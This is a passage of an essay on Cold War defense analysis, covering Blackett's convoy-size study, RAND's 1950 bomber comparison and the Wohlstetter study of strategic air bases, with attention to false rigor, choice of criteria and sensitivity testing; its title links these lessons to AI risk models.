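# Useful models and false rigor in Cold War defense analysis, and what they show about AI risk models

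## Operations research, systems analysis and game theory

During the Cold War, the United States government paid mathematicians, physicists and economists to advise it on wars that had not happened. They calculated which bombers the Air Force should buy and where it should base them, how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, and which threats an enemy would believe. Officials learned something new and true from some of this work, but some of it had false rigor, meaning formal precision that gives a conclusion more authority than its inputs and assumptions support. The two are hard to tell apart because a good study and a bad one can contain the same equations. People who now build mathematical models of AI risk face the same difficulty.

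The oldest of the analysts' methods was operations research (in Britain, operational research), the use of data and calculation to improve how existing forces use their equipment. Analysts study records of past operations to produce advice that a commander can try next month. Early in the Second World War, for example, British aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode at 100 feet or more, because the average German submarine (U-boat) had time to dive that far before the aircraft arrived. According to McCue's review of *Blackett's War*, the physicist E. J. Williams realized that a submarine at that depth had also moved sideways to somewhere the pilot could not guess, so the only ones worth aiming at were those that had dived late. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026) reports that the new setting was 25 feet and that captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new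 explosive.

Systems analysis compares alternative future forces or policies by their cost and effectiveness, usually with assumed data. The analyst starts with designs for weapons that may not exist yet, estimates of their price, and a guess about the enemy's future forces. The analyst then ranks the options by a chosen quantity, called the criterion, such as targets destroyed per dollar.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann began it in 1928 by thinking about poker. To use it, an analyst lists the options open to each side and assigns a number to what each side gains or loses under every combination of choices. The theory then gives the best plan for a player whose opponent is also choosing well. The numbers can come from measurement, but the mathematics does not require it.

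A familiar account of these methods ranks operations research highest, as grounded in fact, and game theory lowest, as empty and dangerous. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led much of Britain's wartime operational research, gave this ranking weight when he attacked the nuclear strategists in 1961. The ranking may be right, but it is a claim about particular studies, so this section examines how one of Blackett's own worked.

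### The convoy study

Blackett took charge of operational research at the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy, in December 1941. By the autumn of 1942 U-boats were sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic at a crippling rate. More escort ships and air cover would have helped, but neither could arrive quickly, so Blackett's group looked for a way to reorganize convoys that the Navy could adopt at once.

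The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about forty merchant ships the best size and forbade convoys of more than sixty. It also had a rough rule that a convoy of N merchant ships should have 3 + N/10 escorts, which gave five escorts to a convoy of twenty and nine to a convoy of sixty. Nobody seemed to know where the rule came from. Blackett, whose account Weapons and Warfare quotes at length, pointed out that the rule was inconsistent with the belief that large convoys were more dangerous. Three convoys of twenty had fifteen escorts between them, but if they merged, the rule required only nine. If nine escorts protected sixty ships as well as five protected twenty, then a convoy of sixty with all fifteen escorts must be safer than three separate convoys of twenty with five each.

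The group had found this inconsistency only on paper. It then went through the losses of the previous two years. Convoys of fewer than forty ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while convoys of more than forty, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 percent. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one. The large convoys were two thirds bigger on average but lost no more ships each, and perhaps slightly fewer.

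Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, and a surprising correlation was not going to be enough. His group spent several weeks collecting evidence on how the sinkings happened, including what captured U-boat men told their interrogators. They split a merchant ship's risk into three steps:

1. A U-boat has to sight the convoy. The chance of this was nearly the same for large and small convoys.
2. The U-boat has to get through the screen of escorts. The chance of this depended only on how many escorts there were per mile of perimeter.
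3. Once inside, the U-boat sinks some ships. The number was the same whatever the size of the convoy, because there were always more targets than it could attack.

A convoy's merchant ships fill an area, while its escorts guard the perimeter, which grows only with the square root of the area. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, work through the merger of four equal convoys into one. The new convoy has four times the ships and escorts of each original but only twice the perimeter, so its escorts are spaced twice as densely and a U-boat's chance of getting through halves.

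Merging the four convoys cuts losses by more than half. If a U-boat sights a convoy with probability *s*, then penetrates the screen of a small one with probability *p*, and sinks *k* ships once inside, four small convoys lose 4*spk* ships on average. The merged convoy loses *s*(*p*/2)*k*, an eighth as many. If the Navy instead kept the old spacing of escorts, losses would fall to a quarter and half the escorts would be free for other work.

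Blackett did not do all of this himself. In a University of York thesis, Lloyd traces the original statistical analysis to a paper of 27 January 1943 by L. Solomon and V. V. Thimann. By McCue's account, the pattern in the data came first, and another analyst supplied the argument about area and perimeter only afterwards. Before making his recommendation, Blackett also applied a less mathematical test by asking himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. After "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing.

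Losses then fell sharply, which McCue attributes to the advice. That is hard to establish, because losses would have dropped in 1943 with convoys of any size. In the same months the Allies brought in better airborne radar, escort carriers and more long-range aircraft. In May 1943 they sank 42 U-boats, after which Germany temporarily withdrew the rest.

*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from an American analysis of the submarine war, provides better support from a separate set of records. It covers 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships while under escort, while convoys of 30 to 49 ships and those of 50 to 69 both lost an average of 1.0. A ship in the largest group therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. According to the chapter, studies of this kind rest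 on too few sinkings for unquestionable statistical significance, but the agreement between two navies' records is decent evidence.

The American figures fit the explanation less well. The largest convoys had almost the same number of escorts as the smallest (6.8 against 6.5) around a perimeter roughly 1.7 times as long. If the geometric argument were right, U-boats should have got through more often and sunk about 1.5 ships per large convoy, but they sank 1.0. There were so few sinkings that the difference may be due to chance. Still, the advice to sail large convoys was better supported than the theory of why it worked, and *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* itself cautions that a rough match between theory and loss rates does not prove the mechanism.

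### What the convoy study had to assume

Even this study, about as well grounded as military analysis gets, depended on things that nobody had measured, including the criterion for comparing convoy sizes. Blackett's group used the share of ships lost, but Britain needed cargo, and a ship waiting in port for a big convoy to assemble delivers none. In the American chapter's example, a ship's round trip includes 10 days at sea, plus 15 days in port if convoys have 30 ships or 20 if they have 90. The larger convoys lengthen the trip from 25 days to 30, so the ship carries about a sixth less cargo per month (the chapter gives 20 percent). That loss is large compared with what bigger convoys save, unless U-boats are sinking a great many ships.

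The same chapter compares convoys with ships sailing alone. Ships in American coastal convoys in June 1943 carried only 69 percent of what they could have carried alone. If, each month at sea, U-boats sink 4 percent of convoyed ships and 20 percent of ships sailing alone, independent ships deliver more cargo in total for the first six or seven months, and convoys deliver more after that. So the right policy depends on how long the war will last.

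In a sensitivity test, an analyst recalculates with different values of an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. Here the uncertain input is the length of the war, and changing it does change the conclusion. A result is robust if it stays the same across the plausible values of the uncertain inputs. The finding that a ship is safer in a large convoy than in a small one comes fairly close to being robust, but the claim that convoys deliver more cargo is true only of a long war.

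In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, Waters (2023), a former historian for the Naval Staff, describes how the definition of a convoy loss also made shipping statistics misleading. Officials counted ships as convoy losses even if U-boats sank them after they had left their convoy or after the escort had turned back. Every sinking in the tables was real, but counting them this way made convoys look more dangerous than they were and sailing alone look safer.

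The argument for large convoys assumed that U-boats attacked as they did in 1942, one at a time, with each commander slipping through the escort screen to pick his targets. Lloyd and colleagues describe two wartime Royal Navy studies of how the Germans could do better. A group of U-boats under one commander could stay outside the screen and fire long-range torpedoes together into the mass of ships. Against that tactic, a large, dense convoy is a bigger target, and escort density matters much less. Lloyd and colleagues fitted a computer simulation to two real convoy battles, and its results support the Navy's fears. A simulation is weaker evidence than a record of actual sinkings, but no such record exists for this tactic because the Germans never adopted it.

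Game theory is meant for problems like choosing the size of a convoy. The Navy chooses large or small convoys, the U-boat command chooses lone attacks or massed salvos, and the number of ships lost depends on both choices. Analysts could get the losses from lone attacks from records, but they had to calculate the losses from massed salvos. The convoy study gave good advice partly because Germany did not change its tactics in response.

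### From current operations to future wars

General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the US Army Air Forces wanted to keep the scientists after the war. In November 1944 he asked his chief scientific adviser, Theodor von Kármán, and von Kármán's colleagues to "divorce yourselves from the present war" and study future ones. At a lunch meeting at an air base near San Francisco, Arnold pledged ten million dollars of leftover wartime research money to a group of civilians inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, according to American Heritage. The group took the name RAND, from "research and development". Fisher and Walker's *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* dates the contract to December 1945 and the first report, on artificial satellites, to May 1946. RAND became a nonprofit corporation independent of Douglas on 14 May 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional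 society for operations research. The Air Force remained its sponsor.

Many of the techniques carried over from the Second World War, but analysts studying nuclear war could not test their conclusions in the same way. Convoys sailed every few days, so Blackett's group had two years of crossings to study, and if large convoys had been a mistake, they would have seen it in the losses within months. There was no record of a war between two nuclear powers, so later analysts had no cases to compare and could not recommend a change and see how it worked the next time.

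Analysts also had to make assumptions about the enemy's forces. Those studying the 1960 bomber force in 1952 had to estimate the number, range and accuracy of Soviet weapons eight years ahead, which would depend partly on what the United States built in the meantime. Some inputs could still be measured, such as the range of an existing aircraft or the price of fuel. Analysts combined these with the guesses in the same calculation, and they gave the result to the same number of decimal places however much of it was guesswork.

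The analyst also had much more say over the criterion. Everyone at the Admiralty wanted fewer ships sunk, even if cargo was the better measure. It was less clear what the Air Force should want from bombers it hoped never to send. It could want the most targets destroyed per dollar, the most bombers surviving an attack, or a lower chance of war. These criteria might favor different bombers, so whoever chooses among them may settle the result before any calculation begins.

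RAND's staff knew at least part of this. Fisher and Walker report that the logistics research RAND began in the 1950s used expected values, or probability-weighted averages, in its early work. Later researchers turned to sensitivity tests and to solutions that would hold up in several different futures. They also recommended research that would keep options open until the future became clearer. Fisher and Walker admit that typical systems analyses of the 1950s and early 1960s dealt poorly, and often not at all, with political, psychological and organizational effects.

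Game theory was prominent at RAND from the start, and von Neumann became a consultant in December 1947. It had an obvious appeal for people with no data on their subject. But a study that starts from theory can still be useful. According to McCue, when the physicist Philip Morse began the American work on submarines, his team looked at a few of the combat reports, spent a week in isolation working out a mathematical theory of search, and only then went to the data for the numbers. Morse's team had a roomful of reports to go back to, while RAND mostly lacked such data.

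### Questions to put to a study

Five questions help judge this kind of analysis. A study can do well on some and badly on others, and it is not obvious in advance which should count most.

Almost every study mixes measured inputs with assumed ones, so it is useful to find out which numbers came from records, which the analyst supplied, and which most affect the result. The confusion over convoy losses is a reason to ask how the record-keepers defined what they counted.

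A conclusion based on guessed inputs can still be sound if it holds for every reasonable guess. A sensitivity test checks this by varying the inputs, but the result depends heavily on who chooses the range of values. An analyst can vary the accuracy of an enemy missile by ten percent in each direction, find that nothing changes, and never consider that the enemy might use the missile differently.

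One test of an analysis is whether its criterion tracks the goal. Often the goal can't be counted directly, so the analyst uses a proxy, something countable that stands in for it. Late in the war against Germany, many American officers judged bombing by the damage it did to production, and by that measure the coal mines of the Ruhr were a good target. According to American Heritage, Frank Collbohm, an engineer at Douglas who later helped found RAND, objected that Germany was nearly beaten and the Allies would soon want the coal.

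One test of an analysis is whether events or critics could have shown its result wrong. Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed advice from Blackett and Williams on hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, wrote that nobody can forecast a battle "by doing sums". The battle took place, and McCue judges that the sums were more right than wrong. Arguments over how a nuclear war would go cannot be settled by events in this way. Critics can still check a study's arithmetic, change its assumptions and look for options it left out, if the study shows its workings and secrecy does not keep them from seeing it.

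Another test of an analysis is whether it told anyone something new. The convoy study contradicted Admiralty doctrine, and the Admiralty changed its orders. But an analysis can also put numbers on what its sponsor already believed, or never reach the people who need it. By early 1918, a Lieutenant Commander Appleyard had completed a mathematical study of convoy defense, which the Navy printed and then ignored. Waters later found it in the Admiralty's vaults. The physicist Freeman Dyson worked in the operational research section of RAF Bomber Command, which had plenty of data and about fifty people at its peak. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that the section's chief never told the commander, Sir Arthur Harris, anything Harris did not want to hear.

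## RAND's 1950 comparison of bomber designs

In its first large systems analysis, RAND tried to calculate how the Air Force should bomb the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who had worked on military problems during the Second World War, led the study. His team worked out results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and finished soon after the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American officers had expected. The best choice, according to the model, was to carry atomic bombs in a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers like those used in the Second World War. Air Force officers hated this answer. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) calls the study a debacle.

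The study was so broad because RAND hoped to build a complete science of warfare. John Williams, the head of its mathematics department, had argued in 1947 that scientific methods had worked on small parts of warfare during World War II and might work on all of it. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton statistician who advised RAND, had recommended at a meeting in December 1946 that analysts stay close to what they could measure, such as what weapons do to their targets and how many weapons are available. He thought results would become less reliable the further they moved from such data, but the group chose a more ambitious program.

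A total of 400,000 is less exhaustive than it sounds, because combinations multiply quickly. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), Wohlstetter recalled that the economist Charles Hitch, in a RAND course for Air Force officers, described a choice among four to the tenth power alternatives, or just over a million. Ten design features with four options each produce that many, and a little over nine would produce Paxson's 400,000. Comparing every combination does not help much if the best aircraft is missing from the list or the criterion for ranking the designs is wrong.

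### How a criterion can pick the bomber

Paxson sought the most damage for the least money in a campaign of a single strike. An invented example shows why this tends to favor cheap aircraft. Suppose the Air Force has $720 million to spend on one of two bombers. A propeller bomber costs $2 million and has a 50 percent chance of reaching its target, while a jet costs $7.2 million and has a 90 percent chance. Both have a crew of nine. Each bomber that gets through destroys one target and flies home. The enemy shoots down the others on the way in and kills their crews.

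The money buys either 360 propeller bombers, which destroy 180 targets, or 100 jets, which destroy 90. The propeller bombers destroy twice as many targets per dollar, but 1,620 of their crewmen are lost, compared with 90 for the jets.

To count the crews in the same calculation, the analyst has to put a dollar value on their lives. The Air Force would spend $4 million and lose nine lives per target with propeller bombers, or $8 million and one life with jets. If a life is worth *V* million dollars, the totals are 4 + 9*V* and 8 + *V*, which are equal when *V* is 0.5. So the jet is better only if a life is worth more than $500,000. Data about aircraft can't determine what a life is worth. An analyst who leaves crews out in effect values a life at zero, and one who counts only what the Air Force pays values it at roughly the cost of training a replacement.

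Two of the faults that Hounshell finds in Paxson's study can also reverse the ranking, even if the analysis doesn't assign a value to lives. The team didn't account for how little fissile material the United States had for making bombs, and it assumed a single strike.

| What the analyst counts | 360 propeller bombers | 100 jets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed in one strike | 180 | 90 |
| Crew members lost in one strike | 1,620 | 90 |
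| Targets destroyed in one strike, with only 100 bombs | 50 | 90 |
| Targets destroyed in five strikes, with enough bombs | 349 | 369 |

If each aircraft carries one bomb, the propeller fleet needs 360 bombs. With only 100, most of the fleet stays at base, and half of the bombs that do leave never reach a target. The shortage was real, and Wilks had put the number of available weapons on his list in 1946. Secrecy is a partial excuse, since according to American Heritage the Atomic Energy Commission gave nobody at RAND the special clearances for atomic weapons research until July 1947, and then only a few analysts got them. But the problem was visible without an exact figure. In 1947 General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of Air Force research and development, wrote that atomic operations from North America would have to be small, mainly because of the limited stockpile, although nobody had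 yet officially told him how large it was.

In the last row of the table, the surviving aircraft fly again. By the fifth strike the jets have destroyed more targets in total, because 90 percent of them come back each time. How soon they can fly again also matters. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who told senators that a bomber flies two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20 if it has to refuel two or three times in the air. The same paper acknowledges that RAND's major systems analyses had made little use of work on the timing of campaigns.

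Aircraft that the Air Force already owns would change the cost comparison again. Their purchase price is already spent, so only the cost of keeping and flying them counts, which favors the types already in service.

The example also leaves out attacks on bases. The ranking would stay the same if the enemy destroyed the same share of both fleets on the ground, but could change if the short-range bomber lost more, since it has to use bases closer to the enemy, where it is easier to attack. Wohlstetter, who led RAND's study of where to base bombers, told the officers that losses on the ground could often matter more than losses in the air. The course's sample study still left out the enemy's bombers altogether, and he thought it was no worse than most in this respect.

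### Why the Air Force rejected the result

Nearly all the officers who received the study were pilots. According to Hounshell, they rejected it because they wanted a bomber that would perform far better than existing ones, and RAND had offered them many old-fashioned ones. This could mean that they rejected a sound calculation because they liked fast aircraft.

The Air Force was leaning toward jets before Paxson finished. *The development of the B-52 and jet propulsion* (Mandeles, 1998) traces the design of the heavy bomber that the Air Force began planning in 1945. Boeing's first version had six turboprops, turbine engines that drive propellers. Air Force planners raised the speed they asked for from 300 miles per hour in November 1945 to 550 in October 1947. A year later Boeing proposed an eight-jet, swept-wing design that would reach 560 miles per hour over the target.

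The officers had come round to jets slowly, though, and for technical reasons. As late as November 1947, the Strategic Air Command, which would fly the new bomber, asked for turboprops because jets burned too much fuel. But turboprops proved very hard to build, and none had entered service by the middle of 1949. Jets also turned out better than expected. In flight, the experimental XB-47, a swept-wing jet bomber, had only 75 percent of the drag its designers had predicted.

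Officers also had some reason to distrust RAND's calculations about aircraft. In 1947 RAND calculated a shorter range for the B-52 than Boeing claimed, and senior officers used RAND's figures to question the whole program. Then Arthur Raymond, the Douglas engineer who had supervised RAND in its early days, admitted that its analysts had not considered the effect of different cruising speeds. Once they allowed for this, the discrepancy disappeared.

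Politics mattered too. In late 1946 Boeing suggested building a fast medium bomber first, but Air Force officers refused because they thought a heavy bomber would attract more political support. The Air Force was also competing with the Navy for the job of atomic bombing, and a fleet of wartime-style aircraft would have done little to support its case.

The officers would probably have disliked Paxson's answer even if his team had made no mistakes. But the mistakes were serious enough to justify rejecting it, and the clearest one concerned the shortage of bombs. RAND's staff seem to have thought the study had problems beyond the officers' preferences, because they followed it with a major review of their methods.

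None of this shows that the officers' own way of choosing was better. Wohlstetter pointed out that Air Force staff decisions also depended on arbitrary assumptions. He thought people complained more about the assumptions in a systems analysis because the analysts had written them down.

### What RAND's analysts learned

The review was largely about what RAND's staff called the specification problem. Before analysts can find the best system, they have to decide what to maximize and ask whether anyone can find a maximum when so much about a nuclear war is uncertain. RAND's next large study, on air defense, did not solve this problem either, but the analysts were at least open about their inputs. In March 1951, RAND sent the Air Force the main assumptions ahead of the full report and invited it to scrutinize them and the data (RAND 1951). RAND also issued a note warning that aircraft and missiles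 now cost more to make than the study had assumed, and that inflation was only part of the reason. The ranking of designs can change if new designs become more expensive and old ones do not, though it stays the same if all prices rise in proportion.

After the air defense study, RAND gave up analyses this broad and looked for smaller problems where the benefits might be large. Hounshell judges these narrower studies, including the one on bases, an enormous success. By 1957 RAND was also running its week-long course to make Air Force officers more critical readers of systems analysis, with separate lectures on criteria, uncertainty, the relevance of costs and the dollar costs of Air Force systems. Paxson's study probably deserves some credit for this, because it was RAND's first attempt to put a whole bombing campaign into one calculation and it showed how much could go wrong.

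In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a companion to the course, Kahn and Mann (1957) write that almost any honest and technically competent person could produce something useful in wartime operations research. But systems analysis deals with distant wars and unsettled aims, and they write that in this field "competent, honest people often don't do very well".

Kahn and Mann also collected the profession's bad habits in a paper called "Ten Common Pitfalls". They admit that it began as a diatribe, which they softened and stripped of personal examples. One pitfall is modelism, their name for an analyst caring more about the model than about the problem it should help to solve. A study like Paxson's makes modelism tempting, because a team that can rank 400,000 combinations will always have another calculation to run, and none of them will show that there are too few bombs to go round. As a precaution,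 Kahn and Mann end their own worked example with a chapter of criticism that lists what the example omits, such as mixed forces, unconventional tactics and timing.

They classed the product of systems analysis as "considered opinion", somewhere between intuition and scientific fact. In the best case, the analyst has weighed the known facts impartially and explicitly allowed for uncertainty, while in the worst the product is "an extensive and misleading rationalization of a prejudged position". Analysts usually present both kinds as rational, and the value of either depends on who produced it, though readers who can follow the reasoning may judge for themselves.

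Kahn and Mann still thought analysis was worth doing. Admiral Nelson could rely on experience at Trafalgar, they argued, because his flagship was forty years old and still as good as most of the ships around it. By the 1950s, weapons were changing too fast for anyone to gain that kind of experience with them. The pilots who disliked Paxson's bombers knew a great deal about flying, but they had no more experience of a war between two atomic powers than he did.

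Wohlstetter considered running the model less important than asking a useful question, interpreting the results and inventing better systems to compare. He thought analysts forgot this because running the model took most of their time and was the easiest part of the job to teach.

Wohlstetter used an absurd example to warn against narrow criteria. If analysts rank systems by how many bombers survive an enemy attack, they might choose one that keeps the bombers in pieces under concrete in the Antarctic, where they would be safe but useless. One of the broader criteria he suggested was the cost of destroying a given set of targets despite enemy attacks and defenses. This is close to Paxson's criterion, so Wohlstetter did not object to counting dollars. He wanted analysts to account for more of what the enemy could do, and then to check how each system would perform if other things went wrong.

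Hitch had given the officers an example of this. A bomber force that depends on overseas bases destroys 100 targets if it has the bases and 20 if it loses them. A force of very long-range bombers flying from the United States destroys 50 either way. If the chance of having the bases is 90 percent, the overseas force destroys 92 targets on average and looks much better, but an analyst who ranks by the worst case will choose the long-range force. Wohlstetter, like Hitch, thought both were bad choices, because the overseas force is unprepared for losing its bases and the long-range force gains nothing from having them. He wanted analysts to look for a more flexible force, such as one whose bombers could also serve as tankers.

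Wohlstetter gave a smaller example from the study of air bases. After an attack, a runway is useless if aircraft cannot reach it, so analysts had to estimate whether any taxiway would still connect to an undamaged stretch of runway. A computer could test thousands of random patterns of bomb hits, but this might be too expensive for one small part of a study. His answer was to add more taxiways to the design. They cost little, and with enough of them aircraft would almost certainly be able to reach the runway, so analysts did not need to do the calculation.

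## RAND's study of where to base bombers

Wohlstetter's taxiways came from a study of how well American bombers could fight after an atomic attack on their bases. RAND began the study in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff, the headquarters staff of the Air Force. In the resulting report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (RAND R-266), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared four ways of basing the bombers the Air Force expected to have from 1956 to 1961.

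Like Paxson, the team counted targets destroyed and dollars spent, but they took the aircraft as given and asked only where to base them. They also included enemy attacks on the bases, and repeated the calculation for weak and strong attacks to see whether the answer changed.

### The planned force

The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47s in 1956, including a reconnaissance version. The B-47 was a medium-sized jet bomber with a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles (about 2,000 ordinary miles), meaning it could fly that far, drop an atomic bomb, and return without refueling. The Air Force also planned to have about 300 older, heavier B-36s, a wing of the new B-52s, and about 720 tankers, which refuel bombers in flight.

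In peacetime most of this force would sit on 30 bases in the United States. All were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, almost twice the B-47's radius. So when war began, nearly all the B-47 wings that were ready to fight would move to about 70 overseas bases in places such as Britain and French Morocco. Roughly half were operating bases, where bombers would stay between missions, and the rest were staging bases for shorter stops. Wohlstetter and colleagues called this plan ingenious, but it dated from a time when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs.

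They compared four systems, all of which kept most of the bombers in the United States until war broke out:

1. Bombers move to operating bases close to the Soviet Union, as the Air Force had planned.
2. Bombers move to operating bases overseas but farther back.
3. Bombers stay at bases in the United States, and tankers refuel them in the air.
4. Bombers stay at bases in the United States and land overseas only to refuel.

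The main criterion was the cost of destroying most of a fixed list of industrial targets in the first two months of a war. The cost covered buying and running the whole force for three years, including tankers, bases, base defenses, and bombers to replace those the enemy destroyed.

This differed from how the government usually economized on bases. Congressional subcommittees examined base construction separately from aircraft, down to the number of fueling hydrants on a particular field. Air Force regulations told builders to save money by putting buildings close together, and bases parked their aircraft in tight groups for the same reason. These layouts put a whole wing of bombers within reach of one atomic bomb. The team estimated that the bombers lost would cost more than the layouts saved on construction.

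### How the costs interact

The team organized the problem around four distances: from each base to its targets, to good places to enter Soviet air defenses, to its supplies in the United States, and to the places where a Soviet attack could start. Moving a base to improve one distance usually makes another worse.

Basing bombers far from their targets is expensive because the tankers that refuel them burn fuel too. The farther out a tanker meets the bomber, the less fuel it can transfer, so each additional tanker extends the bomber's reach by less than the one before. A B-47 system that costs one unit at the unrefueled radius of 1,750 nautical miles costs three at 3,600, five at 4,200 and ten at 5,200. These figures leave out the bombers that would be likely to turn back or crash when several aircraft had to meet in flight.

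Refueling on the ground was much cheaper than refueling in the air. Building, equipping and supporting a refueling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, not counting the cost of defending the base. In an early comparison, the team costed two hypothetical campaigns in which identical B-47s flew from identical American bases to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. The campaign that refueled only in the air cost 3.2 times as much as the one that refueled on the ground.

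The route into Soviet territory affected how many bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down. The team expected the Soviet Union to have fewer and less effective night fighters than day fighters. The northern routes offered little darkness in summer, so it was better to approach from the south, which overseas refueling bases made easy. Bombers that refueled at bases all around the Soviet Union could also approach from many directions, which would force the Soviets to spread out their fighters. Bombers that depended on tankers would tend to take the short northern routes, where the Soviets could concentrate their day fighters.

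The bombers could fly around some of the defenses, but the detour would require still more tankers for each bomber. The team found the detour worthwhile because fewer bombers would be lost on the way. The Air Force could therefore do the job with a smaller force, which would need fewer tankers in total.

Buying and maintaining a wing cost over 50 percent more at an overseas operating base than in the United States, but supply distance made little difference to the cost, even at 10,000 miles. Local conditions could matter more, and a wing in the Arctic cost more than twice as much as one in a temperate region.

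The team then combined the costs of reaching targets, penetrating defenses and supplying bases, still assuming no attacks on American bases. Operating bombers from bases near the Soviet Union cost about 40 percent more than refueling them there and returning them to the United States. So the ground-refueled system was the cheapest even without counting bombers destroyed on the ground, although the study became best known for its warning about surprise attack.

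### Losses on the ground

A parked bomber is easy to destroy. The team considered a 40-kiloton atomic bomb, equal to 40,000 tons of TNT, aimed so poorly that half of such bombs would miss by more than 4,000 feet. They still expected the bomb to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft on American bases and on most overseas bases.

RAND's analysts estimated that a surprise attack on the Strategic Air Command with 120 bombs, or about four for each home base, could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States. With adequate warning, the loss would be less than 20 percent, because most of the bombers could take off before the bombs fell.

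The Air Force already had an evacuation plan, but many of its bases were too close to the edge of the radar network for the plan to work. Eighteen bases would have less than two hours' warning, and some would have less than one. On a base with a single wing, crews already on alert could get about 65 percent of the aircraft into the air within an hour of the decision to leave.

Making the decision also took time. The Air Defense Command had to judge that the unidentified aircraft on its radar were hostile, and then the Strategic Air Command had to order its bombers to leave. In an appendix, RAND's analysts estimated that these two steps would take about 30 minutes during working hours, an estimate they considered optimistic. At night they could take an hour or more, because someone would have to summon the commanders to their headquarters.

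The team suggested letting a count of unidentified aircraft trigger the evacuation automatically. They would set the threshold low enough that the bombers might take off two or three times a year, which would also give the crews practice. They wanted the Air Force to add radar, move some wings inland, and keep small evacuation crews at bases with the least warning. They also suggested extra taxiways so that ground crews could tow aircraft off the base if they couldn't fly. These recommendations were useful even to someone who doubted the estimate of 120 bombs, because the Air Force could time its own crews and communications.

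Evacuation would not work at most overseas bases. About five sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, and many would have no more than 45 minutes' warning of a high-altitude attack or 15 minutes' warning of a low one. False alarms would also be common so close to the Soviet Union, and a crew cannot evacuate its bomber and prepare it for a mission at the same time. The team thought evacuating even once a week would probably be intolerable in wartime. Yet under the old plan, B-47s might wait overseas for up to three days before their first mission and would return to the same exposed bases after it.

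Moving the operating bases somewhat farther back did not solve this. Distance protects well against ordinary explosives, because an attacker needs many flights to wreck a base and has fewer aircraft that can reach a distant one. With atomic bombs, a single aircraft may be enough. The danger fell sharply only when the bombers were well inside the American radar network, with fighters to protect them and time to leave. The intermediate bases therefore had high refueling costs and most of the danger of the forward ones, and they performed worst of the four systems.

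The Air Force could also have spread its bombers over more bases. Putting only one squadron on each base in the United States would have required 102 bases on top of the 30 planned, and the whole program would have cost over $2 billion. If the bombers were not evacuated, more of them would have survived a small attack, even though the Air Force would have had to buy fewer bombers to pay for the bases. Spreading them out would have brought no gain against 120 bombs, and the team expected the Soviet stockpile to grow much faster than the number of American bases.

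### The case for brief stops

The team preferred a system in which bombers would fly from the United States, strike their targets, and stop at an overseas base for fuel on the way home. Some would also stop on the way out. Crews would not rest at the base, since fresh ones could take over, and bombers would stay only two or three hours at bases near the Soviet Union. A few tankers would help bombers reach targets too far from any base.

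The Air Force would have more refueling bases than the traffic required. It would bury the fuel, protect the pumps from blast, and train teams to repair damage. It would also use the bases at irregular times, send out feints, and leave dummy B-47s on empty fields, so that Soviet planners would waste bombs on bases with no bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues include "random strategy" among these tactics. This is close to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities, so that an opponent cannot predict the choice.

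The study recommended adding overseas bases in northeast Africa and on the Arabian and Indian peninsulas, not giving overseas bases up. Some years later, replying to a general in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter called them "indispensable". But he opposed leaving bombers parked on them for days.

The table shows the cost of destroying the same industrial targets with B-47s while the Soviet Union attacks the bombers' bases. The costs are for three years, in billions of dollars, and exclude what the Air Force already owned.

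| Soviet bombs committed against the bombers | Operating bases near the Soviet Union | Refueling only in the air | Refueling on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.4 | 36.0 | 18.3 |
| 120 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| 240 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 30.2 |

Refueling on the ground is cheapest in every row, but the order of the other two depends on how many bombs the Soviet Union commits. Forward operating bases are cheaper than refueling in the air at 30 bombs and slightly more expensive at 120.

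Attack also raises the cost of the preferred system, by about 65 percent between the top row and the bottom one, mostly because the Air Force has to buy replacements for bombers lost on the ground. But the preferred system costs only slightly more against 240 bombs than the forward operating bases cost against 30.

In the more complete calculation, refueling bombers in the air costs about twice as much as refueling them on the ground, down from 320 percent as much in the early comparison. The ratio fell partly because the team now let the air-refueled bombers take better routes and included the cost of defending overseas bases in the ground-refueled system. These changes reduced the advantage of ground refueling, the system the study preferred, so the 320 percent figure is not the study's final result.

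The comparison in the bottom row is less even-handed than the others. For the forward operating bases only, the team assumed that the Soviet Union would deliver two strikes for every American one, because damage to those bases would delay the next American strike. But this assumption raises the cost of a system the team was arguing against. The row for 120 bombs does not depend on it, and the forward bases still cost 1.9 times as much as ground refueling in that row.

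In other ways the team was generous to the forward bases. Before comparing the Air Force's plan with its own preferred system, the team improved the plan with more radar and antiaircraft weapons, more space between parked bombers, and protection against blast. These improvements added 30 percent to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent.

### An enemy stronger than expected

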